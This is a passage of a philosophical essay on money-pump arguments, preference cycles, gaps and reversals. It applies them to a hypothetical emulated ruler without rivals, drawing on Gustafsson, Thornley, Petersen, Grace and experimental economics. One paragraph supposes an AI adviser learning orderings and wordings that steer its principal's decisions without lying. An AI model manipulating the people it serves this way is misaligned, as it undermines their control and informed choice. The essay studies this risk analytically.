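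These replies are fairly strong against the claim that a ruler with cyclic preferences could be fully rational, but they do much less to show that it would lose anything. A ruler that refuses C against its own preference misses a swap it would have liked but keeps all its wealth. The philosopher Arif Ahmed makes a similar point about self-regulation, a policy of avoiding steps that could lead to an outcome the agent would not have chosen from the full list of plans. He argues that an agent following this policy avoids exploitation even if backward induction shows it to be irrational. Gustafsson calls this irrelevant to his question of whether rationality permits cyclic preferences, but it is quite relevant to whether the ruler would end up poorer.

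Johanna Thoma published a deeper objection in 2020, that the money-pump argument relies on two different standards of good choice. The prediction that the ruler will pay assumes that it should always pursue what it most prefers among the options still open. The verdict that paying is irrational assumes that it should do well by its preferences over all the options it had at the start. Thoma points out that these standards can conflict when someone's preferences are inconsistent, and she doubts that an argument can rely on both. Gustafsson answers that they never conflict for an agent with coherent preferences, so any conflict is the fault of the preferences. That answer should satisfy someone who already accepts both standards, but a resolute ruler accepts only the second, and the argument doesn't show that it must also accept the first.

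### A pump for the Allais pattern

The Allais pattern violates independence but contains no cycle, so it needs a different pump. Gustafsson adapts one from the decision theorist Howard Raiffa.

Suppose a coin toss will decide which of two of Allais's gambles the ruler gets. Whichever one comes up, the trader will then offer the ruler the gamble that people with the Allais pattern prefer to it.

| Coin | What the ruler holds | What the trader will offer for $2 after the toss |
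|---|---|---|
| Heads | 11% chance of $1 million | 10% chance of $5 million |
| Tails | 10% chance of $5 million, 89% chance of $1 million | $1 million for certain |

A ruler with the Allais pattern would accept the trader's offer whichever way the coin landed. Before the toss, the trader offers to go away if the ruler pays $1.

The ruler can work out that if it never trades, it has a 5% chance of $5 million and a 50% chance of $1 million. Making the swaps it knows it would make costs it $2 and leaves those chances unchanged. So it pays $1 to stop itself from making the swaps, although it could have kept the same chances for free by refusing every offer.

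Besides the premises of the argument about cycles, this pump requires that the ruler prefer the cheaper of two gambles when the chances are otherwise the same. This is a modest requirement, and Gustafsson notes that Lara Buchak, a philosopher who defends the Allais pattern, accepts an even stronger principle. Resolute choice would protect the ruler here too, but with the same drawback, because after the toss the ruler would have to refuse a swap it wants.

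The argument for the full independence axiom needs an extra step. A ruler might prefer tea to coffee and still be indifferent between a coin toss for tea or water and a coin toss for coffee or water. This violates independence, but the ruler has no strict preference between the two tosses for a trader to exploit. Gustafsson gets a strict preference by slightly reducing the amount of tea. This step relies on transitivity, and his arguments for transitivity and for full independence both rely on completeness. So the case for the axioms as a whole depends on whether he can show that a rational ruler has no gaps in its preferences.

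### Why gaps are harder to exploit

Suppose the ruler cannot rank restoring a forest against restoring a cathedral, even if the forest gains or loses a few trees. It starts with a plan to restore the whole forest. A trader offers to swap this for a plan to restore the cathedral, and the ruler may accept, since it does not prefer the forest. The trader then offers a forest plan with a few trees missing, and the ruler may accept again. It would then have a plan for fewer trees than the one it started with.

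However, nothing compels the ruler to make either trade. It could accept the cathedral and then refuse the thinner forest, leaving the trader with no particular gain. Gustafsson calls this a non-forcing pump and agrees that it is a poor way to exploit anyone. He argues for an additional principle to build a pump that forces the ruler to accept a loss.

He starts by claiming that it is irrational to give up the whole forest and end up with the thinner one. If a series of choices is irrational, he thinks, at least one choice in it must be irrational. That choice must be giving up the whole forest, because by the time the ruler chose the thinner forest over the cathedral, the whole forest was no longer available, and under premise 3 we ignore it. Later events cannot make a choice irrational, so giving up the whole forest was a mistake even if the ruler would have kept the cathedral. The resulting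 principle of precaution is that one should not pass up an option if doing so might lead to a worse version of it and could not lead to anything one prefers.

With that principle, Gustafsson can make the ruler pay. The trader makes up to four offers, and trading ends when the ruler accepts one.

| Offer | What the ruler ends with if it accepts |
|---|---|
| First | The whole forest, having paid 1 unit |
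| Second | The whole forest, having paid 2 units |
| Third | The cathedral, having paid nothing |
| Fourth | The cathedral, having paid 1 unit |

If it refuses everything, it keeps the whole forest for free. At the fourth offer, it might accept or refuse. Refusing the free cathedral at the third offer therefore risks paying for one later, so it should accept as a precaution. At the second offer, it has to choose between the forest at a cost of 2 units and the free cathedral, and it might choose either. Refusing the first offer therefore risks paying 2 units for the forest when it could have paid 1, so as a precaution it should pay 1 unit for the forest, which it already has.

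In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, rejects this argument, and a commenter on his post finds the principle of precaution implausible. Suppose someone cannot rank apples against bananas. Under the principle, she should take a banana over a gamble that will almost certainly give her an apple but might give her a slightly worse banana. That would make sense if she valued the two fruits equally, since any small risk would break the tie, but there is no tie if she cannot compare them. The commenter also asks why she should avoid the later choice when she could choose well once she gets there.

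### A rule against choosing worse than what one turned down

Thornley proposed a rule for choosing well at the later step. He was mainly arguing against the claim, common in writing on AI safety, that theorems show any agent without coherent preferences is liable to follow a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Thornley examined the theorems people cite for this claim and found that none of them proves it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for example, is not about losses. Money-pump arguments are, but their conclusions depend on further assumptions that may be false.

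His rule forbids choosing an option that the agent likes less than one it has already turned down. Once the ruler has given up the whole forest for the cathedral, it may not take the thinner forest. In the pump with four offers, it may not pay for a cathedral that it has refused for free, or pay 2 units for the forest after refusing to pay 1. It can therefore refuse the first offer without risk of paying more later.

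Thornley also proves that the rule never makes an agent act against its preferences if the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows the offers in advance and reasons backwards from the last one. Suppose the rule did make the ruler act against its preferences. The ruler has turned down X and must choose between Y and Z. The rule forbids Y because the ruler prefers X to Y, so the ruler must take Z, although it prefers Y to Z. By transitivity, it also prefers X to Z. But then Y and Z were both worse than X, and a ruler that looked ahead would not have turned X down.

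So an agent can avoid these losses without maximising any utility function. *Why Not Subagents?* gives the example of someone who prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either of them. No utility function fits these preferences, because anchovy would need the same utility as both pepperoni and mushroom, but pepperoni would need a higher utility than mushroom.

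John Wentworth, another writer on AI safety, has suggested the simpler rule of trading only for something one strictly prefers. The ruler would then never end up with the thinner forest, but it would also refuse the cathedral even when it could later swap the cathedral for a larger forest. Thornley's rule lets the ruler make both trades.

Thornley later amended the rule to allow for bad luck. Suppose the ruler passes up a safe harvest for a gamble that looks better, and the gamble fails. Someone then offers it a slightly smaller safe harvest, which is still much better than what it has. The original rule would forbid the ruler from accepting. Thornley therefore limited the rule to cases in which the agent has not learned the result of any gamble since the earlier choice.

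The rule does not help a ruler with cyclic preferences. Suppose the ruler again starts with A and 100 units, then turns down A by paying one unit for C. When the trader offers B, the rule forbids accepting it, because the ruler prefers A to B. But if the ruler refuses B, the rule forbids keeping C, because the ruler has now turned down B and prefers it to C. The rule also forbids buying A back for another unit, because A with 98 units is worse than the A with 100 units that the ruler gave up. After one paid swap and one refusal, the ruler has no permitted option left. Thornley's proof fails here because it assumes that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, whereas this ruler prefers C to A.

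Other rules based on preferences fail in the same way. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, studies a rule that eliminates every option that is worse than some other, and then every option that the agent considers equal to one already eliminated. With the ruler's cycle, this eliminates A, B and C. Bradley proves that the rule always leaves at least one option if and only if preferences are Suzumura consistent, meaning that no cycle of options, each at least as good as the next, contains a strict preference. Preferences can meet this condition even if they have gaps, but not if they contain a strict cycle.

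Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, used Bradley's rule to strengthen Thornley's result. Petersen's agent considers the plans acceptable to it now and picks one that was not worse than any of the others at an earlier step. If its preferences are Suzumura consistent, nobody can force it into a sure loss, and it will not end up with one by choosing arbitrarily. This holds whether the agent makes a new plan at each step, reasons backwards or resolutely follows its first plan. For an agent that makes new plans at each step under uncertainty, the proof assumes that the chance of an event does not depend on what the agent intends to do afterwards. The proof for backward reasoning does not need this assumption.

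A commenter on Thornley's post points out that any agent, including a ruler with cyclic preferences, can avoid money pumps by never trading, or by refusing the trade that would complete one. But whichever of A, B and C this ruler holds, it prefers another, so if it never trades, it will have to refuse things it wants. A ruler whose preferences have gaps but no cycles can avoid money pumps without ever refusing something it prefers to what it has, as long as it can foresee the offers.

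### What critics said about Thornley's rule

Many replies to Thornley were about his title. Several commenters thought that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is plainly a "coherence theorem", since it proves something about coherent agents. This dispute is about a definition and doesn't affect the argument about the ruler.

Another reply is that following the rule would gradually make the ruler act as if its preferences were complete. Once it has given up the whole forest for the cathedral, it must act as though it preferred the cathedral to any thinner forest. Thornley grants that an agent with a wide enough variety of past decisions would have to act as if its preferences were complete, though he adds that this might take a very long time or never happen. An emulated ruler might last for thousands of years, and if it followed the rule throughout, the order in which it faced decisions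 could settle some of the gaps in its preferences.

Petersen proves that this process does not happen if no new options appear, and that if they do appear, the number of options the agent cannot compare with one another sets a permanent upper limit on it. A commenter on Petersen's post objects that this only moves the problem to the beginning, when the agent picks a plan. Petersen compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot rank hay against water. Once the mule starts walking, we can predict where it will end up, but both choices were open to it when it set out. That seems right about the mule's preferences, but the ruler's subjects might care more about which option the ruler ends up choosing.

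Another commenter doubts that an advanced agent would have gaps in its preferences. Thornley's example of a gap is someone who cannot rank a Fabergé egg against a long-lost wedding album. The commenter expects that a clever agent would think about the choice until it formed a preference. But clever people do think about such choices and still find some of them impossible to rank. An emulation with more time would presumably close some of its gaps, but it could also discover new ones.

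The weakest part of Thornley's defence is the assumption that the agent knows the offers in advance. One commenter imagines an agent that prefers A to B and B to C but cannot rank A against C. It picks C over A, then pays a penny to swap C for B and another to swap B for A. It could have taken A at the start and saved two pennies. Thornley replies that an agent that saw the offers coming would take A at once, but he concedes that the pump seems to work on one that did not. No real ruler would know every offer it would receive. Thornley points out that ignorance can also hurt an agent with complete preferences, which may pass up A in the hope of something better and find that only worse options remain.

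### When the ruler values the path

The argument so far assumes that the ruler cares only about what it ends up with. But suppose A, B and C are capital cities, and the ruler pays to move its court from A to C, then to B and back to A. If it enjoyed the tour, it hasn't wasted its money, just as someone who pays for a holiday and then comes home hasn't.

We have to know what an agent's preferences are about before we can call them cyclic. Thornley illustrates this with an agent that pays to trade vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate and chocolate for vanilla. The agent has wasted its money if it cares about flavours, but it may have got exactly what it wanted if it cares about sequences of trades.

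Sometimes describing the outcomes more carefully removes the cycle. Gustafsson discusses someone who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome and visiting Rome to mountaineering, but prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because staying at home when she could go mountaineering would be cowardly. "Staying at home" covers two different outcomes, one of which includes being a coward. Once we separate them, her preferences are transitive.

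Gustafsson thinks there must be a limit to this. If any difference in history could make two outcomes distinct, no series of choices would count as inconsistent, because one could always reply that A after three trades is not the A that the ruler started with. He therefore treats two outcomes as the same if rationality requires indifference between them. In his view, it is not rational to care, for its own sake, whether a trader has pumped you or whether A was once available for free. The chance to have A for free has gone, and giving weight to it is like sitting through a bad film because you paid for the ticket.

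His limit is a claim about what it is rational to want, and he admits that it goes beyond purely formal decision theory. It is more convincing for trades than for politics, where a ruler might reasonably care whether two provinces reached a settlement by agreement or under threat, even if the terms were identical. To test whether the ruler values the path in a given case, one could ask whether it would rather have skipped the trades and kept A and 100 units. If it would, it was not paying for the path. If it would not, its preferences were never cyclic, so the objection defends this ruler's preferences but not cyclic preferences.

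### What is proved for each kind of inconsistency

For a ruler that looks ahead and cares only about results, the arguments support the following answers.

| Kind of inconsistency | Can a trader make it pay for what it already has? | Can it prevent this without acting against its preferences? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict cycles | Yes | No |
| Allais pattern | Yes, if it prefers the cheaper of two gambles with the same chances | No |
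| Gaps without cycles | Only if it follows the principle of precaution | Yes |

Gustafsson offers only what he calls almost a money-pump argument against violations of continuity. A ruler might hold that no benefit could justify even the smallest chance of an atrocity. It would pay some fixed price to remove a one-in-a-trillion chance, and the same price to remove a chance a thousand times smaller. A trader could therefore charge it that price for a tiny reduction in risk. But the ruler does get a little safety each time, and Gustafsson accepts that this may be less clearly irrational than paying for what one already has.

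Time inconsistency falls outside his arguments, because they hold the ruler's preferences fixed throughout the trades. A trader could still profit from it. The ruler might pay a small fee today to swap $100 in 30 days for $110 in 31 days, and another small fee on day 30 to swap back. If it foresaw its change of mind, it would not pay the first fee. A trader could similarly exploit framing dependence by selling the ruler a policy described in terms of lives saved, then charging the ruler to reverse it after describing it in terms of deaths. This works only until the ruler notices that both descriptions are of the same policy.

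## Who could exploit a ruler that has no rivals

In the first money-pump story, the professor lost $60 because the dean knew which contracts he preferred, chose which one to offer next and kept the money. An emulated ruler would lose something only if somebody could do the same to it. A ruler with no competitors is most likely to be exploited by its neighbours, its advisers or its own copies.

### What an exploiter would need

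Learning the ruler's preferences might be the easiest part of exploiting it. Someone who stole a copy of the emulation could offer it a series of trades, then reset it and try again until a series worked. The real ruler would have no memory of these attempts. Someone without a copy could study the record of choices the ruler would leave if it governed for centuries.

Controlling the order of offers is harder. The dean could withhold one contract until the professor had paid for another, but a ruler with no rivals can take whatever is withheld. Still, the ruler can choose only among options that somebody has thought of and described. It could not draft every law and budget itself, so the people or AI systems that prepared its decisions would control much of what it considered, and when.

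Keeping the proceeds is hardest, because the ruler could cancel the trade, confiscate the payment and punish the trader. An exploiter inside its territory would do better to aim for something the ruler can't easily take back, such as a decision that is hard to reverse.

### Outside powers

If the ruler's power stops at a border, a foreign state can keep what it gains from exploiting the ruler. It could offer a series of treaties, each of which the ruler prefers to the last, and finish by selling back the terms the ruler started with. A ruler that kept losing resources this way might eventually face a neighbour stronger than itself.

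Some people who doubt that money pumps reveal anything about rationality still take them seriously as arguments about security and survival. They think an agent surrounded by hostile traders needs preferences that the traders can't exploit, whether or not exploitable preferences are irrational.

The blog post *Agency and Coherence* gives an evolutionary version of this argument. It describes a hypothetical population of simple replicators that react to their surroundings in fixed ways. Some react inconsistently, turning one situation into a second, the second into a third and the third back into the first. Others never undo their own work, so they are more likely to reach situations that help them reproduce. In lifeless surroundings, the inconsistent replicators fall into traps only by chance, but when consistent agents are present, they set traps on purpose to get resources from their inconsistent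 neighbours.

A common reply is that a hostile environment may explain why humans are as consistent as they are, but an agent without competitors would face little such pressure. This seems right about the ruler, because natural selection requires a population in which some kinds of members come to outnumber others, so it can't act on a single ruler. But selection could return within the ruler's government if the ruler ran many copies of itself and gave more resources to those that achieved more.

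In a 2021 article for AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, Katja Grace argues that the possibility of loss will not change an agent unless the realistic chance of loss is large enough for the agent to make it a priority. She thinks that agents generally face some pressure towards coherence, but that it may often be too weak to matter.

Even a ruler with neighbours has an easy way to avoid exploitation. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, say that ordinary people rarely meet an open money pump outside confidence tricks. They suspect that simple habits, such as ignoring unsolicited offers, protect people more than consistent preferences do. A ruler could similarly refuse any treaty that returned it to an earlier position at a loss.

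### Advisers who choose the questions

An adviser could exploit a cycle in the ruler's preferences without taking any payment. Suppose the ruler prefers policy A to B, B to C, and C to A, and the adviser presents the policies two at a time. The ruler chooses between two of them, then compares the winner with the third.

| First question | Policy left for the second question | Result if the ruler takes each question as it comes | Result if the ruler looks ahead |
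|---|---|---|---|
| B or C? | A | A | C |
| C or A? | B | B | A |
| A or B? | C | C | B |

When the first question is B or C, a ruler that takes each question as it comes picks B and then drops it for A. A ruler that looks ahead picks C, because B would lose to A in the second question, whereas C would beat A. Looking ahead changes the result for every order of questions, but the adviser can still get whichever policy it wants by choosing a different order. A ruler with a consistent ranking would end up with its favourite whatever the order.

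Perhaps few people have strictly cyclic preferences, so an adviser might have more success by changing the kind of question it asks. *Preference Reversal* (Braga, 2003) reviews experiments in which people answered different kinds of question about the same options. In one, they compared pairs of products or public programmes, one of higher quality and the other cheaper. When asked to choose between them, they favoured the higher-quality one in 51% of answers.

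Other participants named a cost at which the two would be equally attractive. If someone says that a $55 million road-safety programme would be as good as its rival if it cost $40 million, she must prefer the rival at the current price. By this method, only 15% of answers favoured the better option. An adviser who wanted the cheaper programme could therefore ask the ruler what the better one was worth instead of which one it wanted.

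In another experiment that Braga describes, people compared jobs with different salaries and holidays. They made a series of choices in which one salary moved up or down until the two jobs seemed equally good. When the purpose of the series was obvious, 34% of the resulting preferences were for the job with the higher salary. When the experimenters hid the purpose by mixing several series together, 52% were. An adviser might achieve something similar by spreading related questions over several weeks.

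Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden found more cycles when a table lined up what two gambles would pay on each draw than when it showed the gambles separately. An adviser who knew this could change how often a ruler's preferences cycle by reformatting a briefing.

Braga cautions that the answers about jobs and programmes had no real consequences, and that some questions were ambiguous. A ruler would have more reason to think carefully about a real budget. But preference reversals persist when people play for real money, so careful thought might not prevent them.

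An adviser could use all of these methods without making a false statement, so a ruler that checked its briefings only for lies would miss them. The adviser might not intend to manipulate anyone. If engineers trained an AI subordinate to get proposals approved, it might learn which orderings and wordings worked on this ruler, just as it would learn which proposals the ruler liked. The ruler could protect itself by having somebody else ask it the same question in a different form, but it would then have to decide which of its answers to follow.

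### Copies that disagree

Copies of the ruler would know one another's weaknesses better than any adviser could. If each copy wanted its own happiness, one might use that knowledge to take resources from another through trades. The losing copy would be worse off, but the ruler's total resources would fall only by the amount used up in trading.

Copies could also have a preference cycle as a group even if none of them has one alone. Suppose three copies govern by majority vote. After a morning spent on different problems, one prefers policy A to B to C, another prefers B to C to A, and the third prefers C to A to B. Two of the three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Whoever set the order of the votes could choose the result, just as the ruler's adviser could. Each copy's preferences are already coherent, so making the copies individually coherent would not solve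 the problem.

If the copies took turns in charge, they could waste a great deal of effort without anyone arranging it or any copy sabotaging another. AI Impacts compares inconsistency to two people who keep taking turns driving and want to go to different places. Another comparison is a company that cycles through three chief executives, trying to expand into textiles one week and to cut everything outside its main business the next.

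### Waste without an exploiter

A single copy could also waste resources by changing its mind. Unlimited power might make this worse, because every option would always be available. Someone who would rather be near apples than bananas, bananas than carrots, and carrots than apples could walk in circles around a room that contained all three.

Suppose each change of policy uses up 1% of whatever the ruler has at the time. After n changes, the share it has left is:

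0.99ⁿ

If each change uses up 1% of the ruler's remaining resources, the ruler would lose about half of them after 69 changes, or 23 rounds of a cycle between three policies. After 1,000 changes, it would have about 0.004% left. If each change used up 10%, the ruler would lose half after seven changes, while at 0.1% it would take 693.

Economic growth could hide the loss. If the ruler's resources grew by 2% a year and it changed policy once a year, it would have almost twice its original resources after 69 years. Without the policy changes, it would have almost four times its original resources.

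A ruler might not go on like this. It would change policy only if it preferred the new policy enough to give up 1% of everything, and it would have plenty of time to notice the pattern. However, the backward reasoning that protected it from a trader with three offers starts from the last offer, and a ruler that expected to govern forever might have no last change to reason back from. It could still decide to stop, but it would then have to live with a policy it liked less than an available alternative.

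This kind of waste does not require a strict cycle. The student's advisor had a consistent ranking every day, but her ranking changed between days. A ruler whose ranking changed in the same way, and which moved its capital each time, would spend resources on every move. Since people do change their minds, waste is a more likely problem for the ruler than a trader who exploits cyclic preferences.

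Consistency can also be a disadvantage if it slows an agent down. A commenter on *Agency and Coherence* compares a consistent agent that takes one unit of time per step with an agent that takes 0.99 units but acts inconsistently on 1% of its steps. In a task of up to 68 steps, the faster agent has a better than even chance of making no mistakes and finishing first. A ruler that reviewed every decision for consistency could lose more through delay than it gained by avoiding inconsistency.

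A ruler without rivals could also waste a lot without being overtaken. Its subjects might bear much of the harm, because they would have to live through each change of policy.

### How much a trader could take from shoppers

In *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011) estimated how much a trader could take from ordinary people. They looked for pairs of shopping trips on which someone bought basket A when she could have afforded basket B, then bought B when she could have afforded A.

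For example, suppose a shopper buys these baskets in two months with different prices.

| Month | Price of coffee | Price of cereal | What she buys | What she pays | What the other month's basket would have cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $2 | $1 | 4 coffees, 2 cereals | $10 | $8 |
| Second | $1 | $2 | 2 coffees, 4 cereals | $10 | $8 |

Each month she pays $10 for one basket when the other costs only $8. A trader who bought each basket at the prices of the other month could sell her both for $10 and make $4 in total. That is 20% of the $20 she spent, so her money-pump index is 20%. In general, if she buys basket x at prices p and basket x′ at prices p′, the index is:

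[p·(x − x′) + p′·(x′ − x)] / (p·x + p′·x′)

Here p·x is the cost of basket x at prices p. The top line is what the trader could gain, and the bottom line is what the shopper spent. For longer cycles, one adds a term for each basket.

Echenique and colleagues applied this to two years of food purchases by 494 households at four grocery stores in a Midwestern American city, grouped into 26 four-week periods. The purchases of 396 households contained at least one inconsistency. The index averaged about 6%, or about $12.80 of the average monthly food bill of $213. Few households had a typical index above 10%.

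These are estimates of what a hypothetical trader could have gained. Echenique and colleagues call the trader "a fictional character". The average household was inconsistent in only about three of the 325 possible pairs of periods, so a trader could not have collected 6% of its food bill every month.

Even these small inconsistencies may not have been real. The researchers knew the shelf prices but had incomplete information about coupons. They could not rule out that errors in the recorded prices explained every inconsistency, although they acknowledge that their test tends to miss real ones. The study suggests that inconsistency costs shoppers little when shops are not trying to exploit it. It is weaker evidence about what would happen to a ruler whose advisers were trying to exploit its inconsistencies.

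### What happened when experimenters pumped people

Economists have also studied what people do after losing money to a pump. Most of this work uses preference reversals between a safer bet and a long shot. An early example is *Preference reversal and arbitrage* (Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien, 1985), where arbitrage means profiting from somebody's inconsistent prices and choices.

Suppose a participant chooses the safer bet but prices the long shot at $6 and the safer bet at $4. The experimenter sells her the long shot for $6, swaps it for the safer bet, which she said she preferred, and buys the safer bet back for $4. She has lost $2 and has neither bet.

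In *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, Chu and Chu (1990) put inconsistent participants through losing trades of this sort. According to Loomes and colleagues, participants who faced the same bets again quickly learned to give answers that nobody could exploit, and they did the same with new pairs of bets.

Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2001) found in *Rationality spillovers* that the lesson carried over to imaginary gambles in which the prizes were experiences, such as seeing a grizzly bear, and nobody could profit from an inconsistent answer. Cherry and Shogren later found that teaching people about money pumps with imaginary examples had the same effect, without any real loss.

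Ordinary markets make preferences consistent less reliably. John List and Daniel Millimet studied more than 800 people in a field experiment and concluded that market experience makes preferences more consistent. But when Loomes and colleagues ran repeated markets in which nobody money-pumped the participants, preference reversals did not fade. A different inconsistency did shrink, namely the gap between what people would pay for something and what they would accept to give it up.

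A ruler's preferences might stay inconsistent because people in a market lose money on only some of their mistakes. Suppose a lottery ticket is worth $5 to Ann, but she bids $8 for it in an auction. If the price turns out to be $7, she buys the ticket, regrets it and bids less next time. If the price is $10, she doesn't get the ticket, so her mistake costs her nothing and she has no reason to correct it. A ruler would probably have many inconsistencies that, like Ann's bid in the second case, never lead to a loss it would notice.

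People can also become more consistent by copying prices. *The preference reversal phenomenon* (Cox and Grether, 1996) found that after five rounds of an auction, people's prices generally agreed with their choices. But Loomes and colleagues point out that the prices people asked for had followed the market prices they saw earlier. In another experiment, people bid repeatedly for coffee mugs, and their bids rose over time when the rules set the price near the highest bid and fell when the rules set it near the lowest. If the auctions had only helped people discover what a mug was worth to them, the rules should not have mattered. If a ruler learned from prices in this way, whoever supplied the prices could influence what it valued, even as its choices became more consistent.

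### Did the participants' preferences change?

Chu and Chu's experiment required participants to trade, so they could escape the money pump only by changing their answers. It is less clear whether they also changed what they wanted.

The results with imaginary gambles suggest that participants were doing more than avoiding losses, since those gambles could not cause any. But they mainly lowered their prices for long shots. Overpriced long shots seem to cause most preference reversals, so participants may have corrected their prices without changing which bets they preferred.

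Two other studies support this explanation. Kim and Hoffman (2015), in *The Role of Pre-play Learning in Understanding and Eliminating the Preference Reversal*, let people watch the bets played before making any decisions. The reversals disappeared, although nobody had lost money to a pump. Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz (2010), in *Preference Reversals*, reanalysed earlier experiments. When people had a financial incentive to answer truthfully, a model with stable preferences and random mistakes fitted the data as well as any model could.

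A result from Cherry and Shogren fits less well. They found that people who had learned about money pumps also put lower prices on long shots in unrelated tasks. These people may have been correcting the same mistake there, but they may also have become suspicious of long shots in general, which could make some of their prices too low.

These experiments are therefore weak evidence that losses would lead a ruler to repair cyclic preferences. Someone who overprices a bet can correct the price without changing which bet she prefers. A ruler with cyclic preferences would have to reverse one of them, and it could not learn which one from losing money. Unlike the participants, it could also just refuse the next trade.

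## Whether an inconsistent ruler has reason to change its values

A ruler that kept losing resources because of its inconsistent preferences might still keep those preferences. It would change them only if, judging by the preferences it already had, it saw the losses as a reason to. Most arguments that an inconsistent agent has such a reason are about designed AI, so applying them to an emulated human is an inference.

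### The case for reform

Omohundro (2009) argues in *AGI-08 Talk* that an AI system that can rewrite its own software will try to make itself consistent even if nobody is exploiting it. Business competition and natural selection push agents towards consistency only where a competitor is already exploiting a weakness. A system that studies its own workings can also look for weaknesses that nobody has found yet. Omohundro expects it to remove all of them, if that doesn't take too many resources, until it behaves like an agent with a utility function.

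This argument could apply to a ruler without rivals, because the pressure comes from the agent's own foresight. An emulation is software, so it could in principle edit itself, but finding a preference for one capital city over another in a simulated brain would be much harder than changing a line of code. In the paper behind the talk, Omohundro (2008) calls such tendencies "drives", meaning they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them.

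Omohundro assumes that anyone without a utility function can be exploited. Thornley's and Petersen's results suggest that an agent can avoid exploitation if it can foresee its offers and its preferences have gaps but no cycles, so a ruler might not need to fill its gaps. *AI prediction case study 5* raises another objection, that people seldom try to become more rational and some avoid it on principle. The Puritan John Cotton, for example, warned that learning and wit made people fitter to serve Satan. A commenter replies that beliefs like Cotton's probably come from peculiarities of the evolved human mind. That reply may protect Omohundro's argument about designed AI, but the objection could still apply to an emulated ruler, which would have an evolved human mind.

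Grace (2021) argues in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that inconsistency gives an agent some incentive to change, though it may be weak. The pressure can come from the agent itself, from the people who make it, or from competition with more coherent agents. If a ruler has no rivals and nobody can overrule it, the only pressure left is its own wish to change.

Grace's example is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then agrees to pay $7 for a membership that includes morning classes, and finally accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for evening access and can't attend the classes. An observer could suppose that the program wanted exactly this series of deals. But if it actually wants its user to have a good membership and more money, and weights these aims differently in each comparison,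 it is giving away money for nothing, although it prefers money to nothing. Grace thinks this gives it a reason to change how it chooses, most naturally by changing the preferences that produce its choices.

The AI researcher Rohin Shah, commenting on the LessWrong copy of Grace's essay, says his own doubts are about an earlier step, from being intelligent to having goals at all. Those doubts hardly affect the ruler, since a human plainly has goals. Another researcher, Richard Ngo, says he doesn't know what it means for a real agent to have reason to become a utility maximiser. He compares utility to the health points of a character in a computer game, who dies when they reach zero. Real people have health too, but a doctor trying to design an artificial liver with the most health points would not know where to start. Daniel Kokotajlo replies that a working measure of health points would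 still help doctors decide whom to treat first. A ruler might likewise use a utility function to set budgets without knowing how to build one into its brain.

### If an apple is worth both $1 and $2

*What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (AI Impacts, 2021), also by Grace, gives conditions under which an agent would make its own preferences coherent. The agent must face a large enough chance of loss, be able to detect the inconsistency and change its preferences, and treat the losses as a reason to do so. Grace points out that the agent might instead conclude that losing money is good, because the loss is equivalent to a series of exchanges it wanted.

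Prices show how deep this problem goes. Suppose the ruler is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. It has $100. If it buys an apple for $2, it has $98 and an apple, which it considers just as good. If it then sells the apple for $1, it has $99, which it considers as good as $98 and an apple. So:

$100 ~ $98 and an apple ~ $99

Repeating the trades makes $98 as good as $100, and reversing them makes $101 as good. The inconsistency then spreads to other goods. If a loaf of bread is worth $2, it is worth one apple at the higher apple price and two at the lower. Anything the ruler would exchange for money then has no definite value, much as any statement follows from a contradiction in logic.

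Suppose that becoming coherent would save the ruler $50. If $50 more is no better than $50 less, the saving is no reason to change, and the ruler could equally justify becoming less coherent. The same problem arises when the ruler pays to go round a cycle in its preferences, because it can describe the result either as a loss or as several improvements in a row. It needs a reason to act on one description and ignore the other.

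However, the derivation joins indifferences together, which assumes that they are transitive, and this ruler's preferences need not be. If asked directly, the ruler may well prefer $100 to $99, in which case the derivation shows only that its preferences conflict. But this objection does not explain why the direct comparison should count for more than the two trades.

One possible answer is that the ruler can compare where it started with where it ended. For example, someone might be choosing a prize from three sets of plates.

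| Set | Contents |
|---|---|
| A | 5 lovely plates |
| B | 5 lovely plates and 10 ugly ones |
| C | 5 ordinary plates |

She might prefer B to A because it has more plates, C to B because its average quality is higher, and A to C because lovely plates are better than ordinary ones. If she starts with A and pays 25 cents for each swap, after three swaps she has A again and is 75 cents poorer. She can then see that nothing she cares about has improved, so she has a reason to stop.

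This is a good reply for an agent that cares about results. She compared the plates on different grounds from trade to trade, but the start and the end differ only in how much money she has, and she already prefers more money to less. So her reason to stop comes from a preference outside the cycle.

The example is imaginary, and she might also abandon the cycle for a simpler reason. B contains five lovely plates, so she could throw the ugly ones away and still have a better set than C. If she noticed this, she would probably stop preferring C to B, but she would be correcting a misjudgement about plates, which she could do without losing any money. Some of a ruler's cycles might disappear in the same way once it considered the options properly.

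Another reply is that inconsistency in some of a ruler's preferences may not affect the others. Some people refuse to trade anything they hold sacred, such as a life or a holy place, for money. If a ruler has inconsistent prices for apples but never sells what it holds sacred, its inconsistency about apples can't affect its sacred values. Separate budgets could also limit the damage. A ruler that gave palaces a fixed 1% of its resources could lose at most that 1% through cyclic preferences about palaces.

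Confining an inconsistency to one region of the ruler's preferences resolves the puzzle about indifference, since the ruler still has definite preferences outside that region and can use them to judge the waste inside it. Confinement also makes reform less urgent, because the ruler loses less by keeping the inconsistency the better it is contained.

Even a ruler that wanted to be more coherent might have trouble judging its progress. In *Approximate Coherentism and Luck*, Babic shows that when an agent with inconsistent degrees of belief updates them by the standard rule for learning from evidence, it can become more or less coherent depending on what it happens to observe. He concludes that comparisons of rationality between incoherent agents depend too much on luck. His argument is about beliefs, but a ruler that had fixed some of its inconsistencies might face a similar problem if new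 experience also changed its preferences.

### Whether coherence is worth having for its own sake

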